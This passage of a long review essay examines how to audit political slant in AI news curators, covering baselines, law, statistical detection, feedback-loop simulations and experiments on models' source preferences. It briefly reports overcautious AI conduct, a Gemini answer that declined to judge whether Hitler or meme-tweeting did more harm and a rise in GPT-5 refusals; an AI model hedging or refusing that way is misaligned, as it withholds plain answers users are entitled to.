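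Real pools can be just as lopsided. In Braghieri and colleagues' 2019 data, 37% of articles scored zero and three-quarters of the rest leaned left, or about 47% left and 16% right overall. A curator that copied this mix would be more than 30 points left of an even split. These figures depend on where the raters placed zero, and both raters described themselves as weakly liberal. It is somewhat reassuring that Ad Fontes's politically mixed panels gave an average score of −0.04 to the articles that the model scored as zero.

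An auditor can publish results for several baselines, so readers can see how much the results depend on the baseline. But a company that builds a curator has to choose one as its target, and several are defensible.

### Balance between the parties

Equal treatment of the main political sides is the easiest target to explain, and it doesn't require an editor to decide who is right. The Fairness Doctrine held US broadcasters to a version of it from 1949 to 1987, requiring them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that critics blamed the doctrine for making networks avoid contentious subjects, and that neutrality in general risks giving fringe views equal time.

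Balance can also conflict with the facts. Groseclose and Milyo imagine a newspaper that ran equal numbers of stories calling the economy good and bad under President Clinton. If the economy was better than average, they would call that newspaper conservative. Their own standard, the political center, can conflict with the facts too. In their example, if most of the facts favored free trade but moderates in Congress believed otherwise, a journalist would have to report more facts against it to count as unbiased. Nyhan adds that the center moves, so an outlet might have to change its citations after a big election to remain "unbiased."

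### Proportion to the pool or the public

A curator could instead aim to reflect the available articles. Researchers who build news recommenders have developed metrics for this. In *D-RDW* (2025), "Representation" measures how far the parties' presence in a recommended list departs from their presence in the article pool, and "Alternative Voices" does the same for minority and majority perspectives. This target suits an audit because it isolates the slant the curator adds, which is zero when the list and the pool lean equally left.

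That is a poor defense if the pool is unfair, and an agent can make its own pool unfair by writing one-sided queries. Publishers can also shift a pool by producing more articles. Proportion to the public avoids these problems because it gives each view space according to the share of people who hold it. But it would give an unpopular view little space even if the arguments for it were good, and the right shares would depend on which public the curator serves. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) asks how much diversity is "enough" and tries to derive metrics from ideas about what news should do for a democracy. That seems a better starting point than whichever statistic is easiest to compute.

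### Reliability first

A curator could also choose accurate, well-sourced items and accept whatever political mix results. Hall wants models to present the main perspectives when a question depends on values, but to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. As an example of what to avoid, he cites a February 2024 response in which Google's Gemini reached no conclusion on whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more.

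Under a related standard from the economists Mullainathan and Shleifer, an unbiased journalist reports all the relevant facts or a representative sample of them. Groseclose and Milyo concede that this may be the better ideal for journalists, but think it would be nearly impossible for a researcher to list the facts relevant to a story.

Someone also has to decide which sources are reliable, and that person may be slanted. In the invented example, the screen turned an even pool into one that leaned 20 points left. The right-leaning items may have contained more errors, or the raters may have judged them more harshly. The agent scores 0 either way, because any slant in the screen becomes part of the baseline. An auditor who uses a screened pool should therefore report how many items from each side failed the screen, and why.

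### Slant as readers perceive it

If experts cannot agree on a neutral point, researchers can ask the public. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford did so in the study that supplied the Washington Post's questions. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats did in models from seven. On average, though, answers from Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

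When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant and rated the answers as better. Hall reports that in a second round in late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Models' ratings of slant often differed from people's, which matters for the companies' own evaluations because they rely on models as graders.

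Stray and colleagues went further and defined neutrality by approval. An answer is neutral if no other answer could please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if it has the smallest gap in approval between the sides among all answers that meet this first condition. Without the first condition, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as neutral.

In the study, 7,434 Americans rated five models' answers to 200 prompts collected from Reddit posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers got an average approval of 0.72 from the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also did better with liberals. Grok 4.1 was nearly even, at 0.61 and 0.60, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer did better with one side without losing approval from the other. In Hall's 2025 round, people had rated Grok the most left-leaning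 model. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, so it is hard to tell whether Grok changed.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write answers with one short paragraph for each side. These answers had approval of 0.69 from liberals and 0.68 from conservatives, and best met the definition on 60% of issues. People gave only slightly higher approval, about 0.75, to answers that took their own side. The exception was abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side.

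Hall acknowledges that perceived neutrality does not guarantee accuracy. It can also miss a curator's slant, because people can judge the wording of a briefing but cannot object to the omission of a story they have never heard of. Researchers could also show them the candidate pool, but reading forty articles to judge a selection of five is a lot to ask of a survey participant.

### What the law requires

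US federal policy requires both truth and neutrality without choosing a baseline. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to carry out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI." New contracts for language models must include terms on two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

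Vendors must supply documents such as a model card and give users a way to report violations. An agency may also ask for bias test results. The memo suggests paired political prompts as one test method but sets no passing score. The rules cover models that agencies buy, except national security systems, and expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying them to its own purchases.

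Because the neutrality rule includes the word "intentionally", a developer would not break it if a quirk in a news agent's search tool slanted the agent toward one party. Paired prompts would probably miss this slant too, since they test what a model writes on request.

European Union law focuses more on the range of media people can reach. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism and elections, and offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The European Media Freedom Act requires member states to respect people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media. Neither act prescribes a mix of viewpoints, so a company assessing its own feed still has to choose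 what to compare it with.

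## How small choices add up: statistics and simulation

Even a perfectly fair curator will produce short lists that depart from the auditor's baseline, so a small slant is hard to tell from chance. Collecting more data solves this problem if each choice is independent of the last, but it may not help if the data all comes from one agent that learns from what it has already shown.

### A tilt too small to see

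Suppose a candidate pool is 40% left-leaning, 40% right-leaning and 20% centrist. A curator picks left-leaning items 44% of the time and right-leaning ones 36% of the time, and each pick is independent of the others. Score a left-leaning item as +1, a right-leaning one as −1 and a centrist one as 0. The average score is then 0.08 and the variance is 0.80 − 0.08², or about 0.794. For a list of ten items:

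expected gap = 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 items

standard deviation = √(10 × 0.794) ≈ 2.8 items

A single briefing is almost no evidence of bias, because the noise in one list is about three and a half times as large as the tilt. Around 54% of the slanted curator's lists contain more left-leaning than right-leaning items, but so do 43% of a fair curator's. In 32% of the slanted curator's lists, right-leaning items outnumber left-leaning ones.

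A common standard for a study is a 5% significance test with 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real tilt of the given size four times in five. The number of items this takes is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / tilt² = 7.84 × 0.794 / 0.08² ≈ 970

That is 97 lists. The table gives the same calculation for a larger and a smaller tilt. Its last column adjusts for similarity between items in the same list.

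| Left / right share of picks | Items needed | Ten-item lists | Lists if items correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% | 150 | 15 | 28 |
| 44% / 36% | 970 | 97 | 185 |
| 42% / 38% | 3,900 | 392 | 744 |

Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the tilt squared. With one briefing a day, an auditor could detect the largest of these tilts in about two weeks but would need more than a year to detect the smallest.

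Over a year, the 44/36 curator shows 3,650 items, with about 292 more expected from the left than from the right. The standard deviation of that gap is only about 54. The expected gap grows in proportion to the number of items, but the noise grows only with its square root, so a slant that can't be detected in a single briefing becomes clear when many briefings are combined.

The company that runs the curator can pool thousands of users' briefings and collect 970 items in minutes. But with millions of items, even a trivial tilt will pass a significance test, so the company should report how large the tilt is, with a margin of error, and not just whether it is significant.

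### When items come in clumps

Items in a briefing are rarely independent. They come from the same few queries on the same morning, and if the main story embarrasses the right, several items may lean left together. Ten such items carry less information about the agent's slant than ten items from ten different days.

Researchers who run trials in schools have the same problem with pupils who share a classroom. The methodology guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* multiplies the required sample by a "design effect":

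DE = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of items in a cluster, and ICC is the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike items in the same cluster are. For a ten-item list with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so detecting the 44/36 tilt takes about 1,850 items, or 185 lists. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the auditor would need about 270 lists. Those correlations come from trials on people, though, so an auditor should estimate the correlation for news briefings from the lists themselves.

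Adding more days helps more than adding more items to each day's list. At a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives a requirement of about 97 + 876/m lists for this tilt. Going from 10 items per list to 50 cuts the requirement from 185 lists to 115, and no list length could bring it below 97.

Even separate days may not be independent, because a port strike can dominate the news for a week. If all 70 items in a week correlated at 0.1, the auditor would need about 770 daily lists, more than two years' worth. That estimate is probably too high, since items six days apart should be less alike than items from the same morning.

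An auditor can avoid much of the problem by subtracting the lean of each day's candidate pool from the lean of that day's list. If the news pushes both to the left, the shared movement cancels out. The auditor could also give the agent archived pools from 185 scattered dates, which might take an afternoon instead of six months. But this would not test the agent's memory, and the underlying model's training data may already include how the old stories turned out.

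### Noticing when a curator changes

A year's total can hide a change halfway through. If a company alters its model in July, an auditor would like to know by August. Factories have a similar problem with machines that drift, and one of their tools is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the slant of the list on day t, measured from the curator's usual level and divided by its usual standard deviation. The allowance, k, is usually half the shift the auditor wants to catch. On ordinary days x_t averages zero, so the allowance pulls the sum, C_t, back toward zero. After a lasting shift to the left, small excesses over k accumulate until C_t passes a threshold, h, and triggers an alarm. A second sum, with the sign of x_t reversed, detects shifts to the right.

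The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* demonstrates this on 15 measurements whose true mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. None of the 15 would trigger the traditional rule, which signals only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, signals at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the change. The table gives the chapter's figures for the average number of observations before a signal.

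| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-value rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The single-value rule detects large jumps slightly faster than a CUSUM does, so it makes sense to use both. A sharp change that lasts only a week, like the apparent rise in GPT-5's refusals that Metaxa and Engler recorded, could end before a CUSUM of weekly measurements reached its threshold.

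If a fair curator developed the 44/36 tilt, its daily lists would shift by only 0.28 standard deviations. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with the settings above would take about 115 days to detect the shift. Setting k to 0.14 and h to about 12 would cut this to about 70 days with the same false alarm rate.

An auditor has more reason to suspect a shift after a company announces a new model. The auditor can then use what the chapter calls a "headstart", starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while false alarms become only slightly more common, at one every 430 observations instead of every 465.

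News events can also set off false alarms. Suppose a right-wing minister resigns over a scandal and every outlet covers it for two weeks. The curator's lists might lean one standard deviation further left than usual, which would typically trigger the CUSUM on about the tenth day even though the curator hasn't changed. Subtracting the lean of each day's pool should remove most of this effect. An auditor could also run an older, fixed model on the same pools as a control. If both sums rise together, the news is the more likely cause.

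False alarms also increase with the number of charts. At one every 465 days per chart, an auditor who tracks 50 topics would get one about every nine days, or more often if consecutive days resemble each other. If x_t measures departures from the curator's own past, the method will never detect a slant that was there from the start.

### When early luck sticks

The calculations so far assume that a curator's past choices don't affect its later ones. Memory can break that assumption. The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows what may happen when it does.

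An urn starts with one blue ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same color, and repeats. This rule favors neither color. The balls stand for the stories in an agent's memory, and each draw stands for the agent showing another story like one it remembers.

The chance that the first ball is blue is 1/2. If it is, the urn then holds two blue balls and one red, so the chance of a second blue is 2/3. Two blues in a row therefore have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. So do two reds, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. For n draws, any particular sequence with k blues has this probability:

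k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of getting k blues in total is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. A run of 1,000 draws is as likely to produce 1,000 blues as 500.

In each run, the share of red balls settles because every new ball is a smaller fraction of the urn than the last. But different runs settle at different shares, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of all runs end up more lopsided than 75/25, and one in five more lopsided than 90/10. The average slant is still zero, because as many runs end up mostly red as mostly blue.

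An auditor who averaged 1,000 such agents would report no slant, although most of the agents' users would be getting lopsided news. An auditor who followed one agent for a year would probably find a strong slant with a small margin of error, and a colleague following another might find a slant in the opposite direction. Both results would be correct for the agent studied but wouldn't show how the curator usually behaves.

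The urn is an extreme case because it starts nearly empty. If it started with 50 balls of each color instead, about 95% of runs would settle between 40% and 60% blue. Likewise, an agent that starts with a long and varied reading history should be harder to push toward one side than an agent that starts with two stories.

Memory can amplify a small built-in tilt. Leaving centrist stories out of the count, suppose an agent picks left-leaning over right-leaning stories at odds of 44 to 36 when its memory is evenly divided. Without memory, 55% of the stories it shows would lean left. With an urn-like memory that starts with one story from each side, the median agent would show about 80% left-leaning stories after a year of ten-item briefings. About one agent in six would still have shown mostly right-leaning stories.

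Audits of agents with memory therefore need many runs, and they should report the spread between runs as well as the average. In the one-ball-each urn, the lean of a run (its blue share minus its red share) has a standard deviation of 58 percentage points. Detecting an average lean of eight points would take about 410 runs, and making each run longer wouldn't reduce that number. Real agents probably vary less between runs, but an auditor can't know how much less without running the agent several times.

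Small numbers of runs are easy to misread. Three fair runs will all lean the same way one time in four. The spread is also hard to estimate from a few runs. If leans follow a bell curve, an estimate of their standard deviation can easily be off by nearly half with ten runs, and by about a fifth with 50. A useful report would give the average, the standard deviation and the share of runs that ended more than, say, 20 points from the baseline in either direction.

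Long experiments, such as the radio stations that the company Andon Labs handed over to AI agents, are expensive to repeat. But the early draws in an urn model affect the final share most. After 100 draws, a run's share is usually within ten percentage points of its final value. If agents behave similarly, we would learn more about the spread between runs from 50 two-week runs than from two year-long runs.

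### Loops in simulated shops

Simulations of recommender systems need more assumptions than urn models, but they include readers, articles and retraining. The three below use products, films and local businesses instead of political news, so they measure whether recommendations become narrower or more alike, not whether they favor a party.

One important assumption is how often people accept what the system suggests. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) started with real records of people's activity on MovieLens, Amazon Books and Yelp, and divided the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, the simulation replaced a share of people's actual choices, set by a mixing coefficient α, with the system's recommendations, then retrained the system on the result. In the main experiments α was 1, so the simulated users accepted everything.

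One of the systems used a language model to write recommendations from each user's history. On the film data, its internal representations of users separated into two groups, and the distance between the groups' centers grew from 3.73 to 9.29 over the five periods. With LightGCN, an older type of recommender, the representations separated much less or not at all.

The two groups had nearly identical tastes in film genres, so the growing distance between them is not evidence of political or even cultural polarization. Park and colleagues also defined the groups by where users ended up and then traced them backward, which tends to make earlier distances look smaller and so exaggerate growth. They applied the same method to LightGCN, so the method alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But distances can also grow if retraining merely changes the scale of the representations.

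Park and colleagues also checked which item in each user's history the language model weighted most heavily. For 86% to 92% of users, it was one of the system's own earlier recommendations. When the simulation replaced only half of the choices (α = 0.5), this fell to between 45% and 65%. If the history consists mainly of recent items, even a model with no preference for its own recommendations should weight one of them most heavily for about half of users. The result may therefore reflect how much of the history came from the system rather than a preference for its own recommendations.

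Real choices clearly affected recommendation quality. On the film data, recall (the share of the films people watched that the system had recommended) fell by up to 6% over the five periods when α was 1 and rose by 24% when α was 0.5. Park and colleagues describe the α = 1 setting as a stress test rather than a realistic deployment, but a news agent could come close to it if its memory recorded every story it had shown as something the reader cared about. Recording only what the reader opened or asked about would preserve some human choice in the data.

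Some errors persisted without growing much. A language model that guessed users' occupations was wrong about 93% of the time at the start, and its error rate stayed above 93%. The share of film users it labeled male rose from 85.9% to 86.8%.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, varied the acceptance rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They simulated two years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers, retrained seven recommenders as the data grew, and ran each setting three times. As acceptance rose, individual customers spread their purchases more evenly across products, but with most recommenders, customers as a group concentrated on fewer products.

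If news curators behaved like this, each reader's briefing could look more varied while all readers converged on the same few outlets. An audit of one reader's briefings would find more variety, and auditors would have to compare briefings across readers to detect the convergence.

The simulation's design may explain part of the improvement for individuals. When simulated customers ignored the recommender, 40% of the products they considered came from their own past purchases, so they were bound to repeat themselves. But the overall pattern matches the results of a controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a real retail site, which is better support than the simulation alone.

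The choice of algorithm mattered too. At full acceptance, LightGCN increased the similarity between customers by 110%, while NeuMF, which predicted purchases most accurately, reduced it by 33%. Feedback loops therefore don't always make people more alike.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two older recommenders, which score every product, with two generative ones, which generate a product's code piece by piece, as a language model generates words. The first piece of the code picks a broad region of the catalog, and later pieces narrow the choice. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated user chose one of five recommended products, and Yang and colleagues then retrained the recommender on everyone's choices.

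For office products, two users' lists ended with an average overlap of 0.223 under SASRec, an older system, and 0.064 under OneRec, a generative one. Overlap is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on either. For five-item lists, that is about 1.8 shared products under SASRec and 0.6 under OneRec. But for toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four systems (0.057), just above SASRec (0.050), while TIGER, the other generative system, had the least (0.014).

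All four systems recommended popular products more over time. TIGER's recommendations also narrowed in a way that a count of products might miss. In office products, items whose codes began with one of the ten most common first parts made up 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. A news curator that narrowed like this might still show many different stories, but on fewer subjects.

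Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. As the urn shows, one lucky or unlucky run could produce a gap as small as the one between OneRec and SASRec on toys. The larger gap on office products is more convincing, but nobody can estimate its margin of error without repeated runs.

### Audiences that pull models apart

A curator can also pick up a slant from the people who use it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ask in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* whether Democrats and Republicans could make AI models diverge by choosing different ones. This would require a loop in which politics affects which model people choose, feedback from a one-sided audience changes the model, and people notice the change and sort themselves further.

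The evidence for the first link comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid participants for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

Törnberg and colleagues tested the second link by training two copies of each of three models on simulated feedback about survey questions. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. They then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B, averaged over five runs each.

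In each of the five runs of each model, the average difference was in the expected direction. If both directions were equally likely, all five runs of a model would go the expected way one time in 32, which gives the reported p-value of 0.031. This is the lowest p-value that five runs can produce on this test, so more runs would be useful.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the training. Gentler training produced differences on only 3% of questions for Qwen and 4% for Mistral. In a separate experiment with a smaller Qwen model, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's own audience with the general population, and the copies' disagreement fell from 32% to 4%. By then both copies were learning from the same population, so 4% is a rough guide to how much they would differ by chance.

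For some models, the effect also spread to subjects left out of the training. When Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole area such as economic policy from the feedback, the Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of questions in that area under one prompt format and 34% under another. The other models' results were weaker and less consistent. If article selection works the same way, feedback on immigration stories could shift a curator's choice of tax stories. However, these tests covered only survey answers.

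Törnberg and colleagues had no direct evidence for the third link, so they simulated the whole loop with 5,000 users and four models over 100 steps. Each user has a fixed political position, x, between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and tends to choose a model with a nearby position, z. The likelihood of choosing a model is proportional to exp(−α|x − z|), where α now measures how much users care about political fit. Each model then moves toward its audience:

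z(t+1) = z(t) + η[f(t) − z(t)] − λz(t)

Here f is the average feedback from the model's current users, η is how quickly the model learns from it, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back to the center.

With the main settings, small initial differences between the models grew. Their final positions correlated at 0.974 with their initial ones, so a model that started slightly left usually ended further left. Chance variation among the 5,000 users mostly averages out, so the outcome depends on the models' starting positions, whereas in the urn it depends on luck in the first few draws. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from a random mix of users, the divergence largely disappeared.

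The result depends on α. When the differences between models are small, the equations imply that they grow only if:

0.41 × α > 1 + λ/η

The 0.41 is the simulated users' average distance from the center. With the main settings for η (0.05) and λ (0.01), α must exceed about 2.9. Törnberg and colleagues set it to 4.

They based that value on the earlier experiment, in which the partisan gap in model choice was 19.9 percentage points in one task and 10.3 in another. But the same gap could mean that people care a lot about a small political difference between models or only a little about a large one. The experiment did not measure how different the models seemed, so the researchers tried two assumed differences, one twice the other. The larger gap gives an α of 4.0 or 2.0, and the smaller gives 2.1 or 1.0. Only 4.0 is above the threshold.

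Habit could still make the models diverge, because in the simulation a tendency to return to the same model strengthens the divergence. Törnberg and colleagues say that some plausible settings lead to divergence and others don't, and that their simulation doesn't predict that models must drift apart. A survey asking people how far apart they think Grok and Claude are would considerably narrow the range of plausible settings.

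### How far to trust simulated users

The simulated users in all four studies are much simpler than real readers. In the main EchoTrace experiments, they accept everything. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated customers follow a formula that leaves out price and brand loyalty. Törnberg and colleagues' synthetic Democrats all prefer whichever available answer is most popular among real Democrats, so their feedback is more uniform than a real audience's.

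Yang and colleagues' simulated users look the most lifelike. A language model, Qwen3-8B, simulates each one, using a profile based on a real person's purchases and a memory of recent choices. But each simulated user has to choose one of the five products in every cycle. It can't ignore them all, close the app or hear about something better from a friend, and any of these would weaken the loop. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the users against real behavior, and they warn against treating the size of their effects as an estimate for real people.

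A language model that simulates the reader of an AI news curator may approve of the curator's choices too readily, because the two models may have learned similar preferences from similar text. An auditor could check for this by using several unrelated models as readers and seeing whether the results change.

Simulations are more useful for comparisons than for forecasts. If pooling feedback reduces divergence under many different assumptions about users, it is probably worth trying on a real system. But applying a number such as 9.29 or 87% from a simulated shop to a news agent would be a mistake.

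Researchers could test simulated readers against the logs of a real curator. They would build the readers from the first six months of logs, show them what the curator showed people in the next six, and compare their clicks with the real ones. The comparison should cover the average click rate, how much individual readers' habits changed over the second six months, and how far apart those habits ended up. A simulated reader who is slightly too loyal to familiar outlets might match the average click rate and still produce a large false slant after a year of simulated interaction with the curator.

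## Experiments on which items and sources models choose

Simulations assume a tilt, but experiments on real models can measure its size. Researchers usually give a model a fixed pool of candidate items and record what it picks as they change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the request or the newspaper's name above a story.

### Ten posts out of a hundred

Pagan and colleagues asked three models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to pick the top ten posts from pools of 100. They tested each model on three networks (X, Bluesky and Reddit) with six prompts, for a total of 54 conditions, each with 100 random pools. The models made 54,000 selections, not the 540,000 that the paper reports, which is the number of posts in all the pools (54 × 100 × 100).

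The researchers converted each difference between the selected posts and the pools into an R², the share of a feature's variation that goes with being selected. For a numerical feature:

R² = d² / (d² + 4)

Here d is the gap between the selected posts' average and the pool's average, in standard deviations. Polarization had the largest R², averaging 0.055, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5. The author's political leaning had an R² of 0.013.

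The effect is small but visible in a list of ten posts. On X, the only network where the researchers could infer authors' leanings, right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% of the pool and left-leaning authors 17.9%. Most of the other authors had no clear leaning. A top ten that mirrored the pool would have 4.3 posts from the right and 1.8 from the left, but the models' lists averaged 3.9 and 2.7.

On these averages, right-leaning authors still had the larger share of the lists, although Pagan and colleagues say that the models inverted the pool's political makeup. The lists lean 13 points to the left of the pool and 12 points to the right of an even split.

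The estimate also depends on a small number of authors. The X posts came from 279 authors, and two small language models had to agree on each author's leaning. If authors posted about equally often, only about 50 counted as left-leaning. A few prolific activists could account for much of the tilt, and all three models would show it because they ranked the same people's posts. Resampling whole authors instead of single posts would show how uncertain the result is.

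### How the prompt changes the selection

The models never saw authors' names, so names did not cause the left tilt. When Pagan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the selections, polarization, topic and toxicity were the most useful features, and the author's leaning helped very little. The tilt probably arose because left-leaning authors in this sample wrote more of the kinds of posts that the models favored, in which case hiding authors' names will not remove it.

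The table shows how each prompt changed the selections from X, in percentage points averaged over the three models. The last column gives the shift the paper reports for one side.

| What the prompt asked for | News posts | Authors' leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Thought-provoking posts that start debate | +41.8 | Left +16.7 |
| No stated aim ("Rank these posts") | +35.4 | Left +14.4 |
| Likes, shares and comments | +28.1 | Right +3.6 |
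| Informative and educational posts | +18.8 | Right −12.4 |
| Posts that interest a general audience | −3.9 | Right −10.5 |
| Popular or viral posts | −9.2 | Left −0.1 |

The two prompts that brought in the most news also produced large left tilts, and the popularity prompt did neither. But right-leaning authors lost 10.5 points under the general-audience prompt, which slightly reduced the share of news, so topic can't fully explain the tilt.

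The neutral prompt, "Rank these posts," had the second-strongest pull toward polarized posts. It raised their average score by 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.231 for the debate prompt and 0.157 for the engagement prompt. Leaving out an editorial aim therefore doesn't make a curator neutral. The rest of the prompt called for the most "relevant" posts but didn't specify what they should be relevant to, so the models had to use their own standard.

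However, the polarization scores may partly measure whether a post is about the news. The same classifier produced the polarization scores and the topic labels, and each platform's average score nearly matches its share of news posts: 0.45 and 45% for X, 0.80 and 78% for Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% for Reddit. Preferring news to diary entries is much less worrying than preferring divisive posts to calm ones. Comparing selected and rejected posts within the news category would help separate these two preferences.

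*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that the Grok layer of X's ranking system can label each post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. The released code does not use this label for ranking. It can log how many posts with each label a viewer received, but this logging is off by default, and the audit could not determine whether X has turned it on. With those logs and the same counts for the candidate posts, X could directly measure how its feed selects posts by political inclination.

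### The same story under another name

News items usually carry an outlet's name, and a model may favor an item because of that name even when the content is equal. This tendency is called source preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. The researchers had a language model write 25 pairs of short news stories, each pair covering one event in different words. They then attached the names of 60 real outlets to the stories and asked each model which story better met journalistic standards. An outlet's score was the percentage of its comparisons that it won.

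Every outlet would score near 50% if a model ignored outlet names, whereas a strict ranking of outlets would spread the scores evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Khan and colleagues also asked the models which of two outlets had higher standards, without showing any stories. The table gives the standard deviations for six of the models.

| Model | Asked about outlets | Choosing between stories |
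|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Most of these models came close to a strict ranking of sources when asked directly. Their preferences were weaker when they had stories to read, but usually still strong. DeepSeek-Llama's preferences nearly disappeared, although it shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B, so later training must affect how much a source's name influences a model's choices.

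Asking a model which news sources it trusts is a poor substitute for observing which ones it chooses, because its stated and actual preferences can be opposite. GPT-4.1-Mini favored sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but favored those with more when choosing stories. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts from invented sources and compared their choices with their stated views of the sources' credibility. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' choices and stated views differed significantly in direction.

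### Left-wing articles or left-wing outlets?

Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a site that presents left, center and right coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers ran the test with outlet names hidden, with names shown, with an added instruction to ignore preconceptions about sources, and with names swapped between two of the three articles.

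Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets when the outlets' names were shown. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices largely followed the names. An article from a right-leaning outlet was chosen much more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist one.

The swaps suggest that the models mostly prefer certain outlets, whatever those outlets publish. An auditor who saw only the original choices might mistake this for a preference for left-wing arguments.

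Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, put numbers on the tilt. They gave five models 1,340 questions about news events, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and counted which articles the answers cited:

CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

The Citation Preference Index ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. A score of 10.6% means about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left, which is roughly the 44-to-36 tilt that an auditor would need 97 ten-item lists to detect. Six ordinary search algorithms, which match articles to the question, scored between −2.8% and 1.6% on the same material.

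Removing the outlets' names reduced the models' tilt, and swapping the names reversed it. The models also identified an article's political side much more accurately from the outlet's name than from the text. GPT-4o was correct 99.8% of the time when given only the name and 64% of the time when given only the text.

### Newer models in live search

Most of the models in these news experiments are now old, and many are small. But larger models generally had stronger source preferences in both Khan's and Dai's experiments, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

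*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found source preferences in 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models ran live web searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers, but not for news. A separate model that could not see the sources' names judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

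Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. The researchers also compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. When a model picked only one of the two, it picked the worse result a median of 68% of the time if that result came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it avoided. When the sites were reversed, it picked the worse result 2% of the time.

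The same runs determined which sites counted as preferred, so differences in quality that the requirements did not cover may explain part of this gap. A better-controlled test kept the text fixed and swapped the source names. For scholarly papers, the closest of the three categories to news, GPT-5.6-Luna chose an item 14 percentage points more often when it carried a preferred source's name, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 13.5 points more often.

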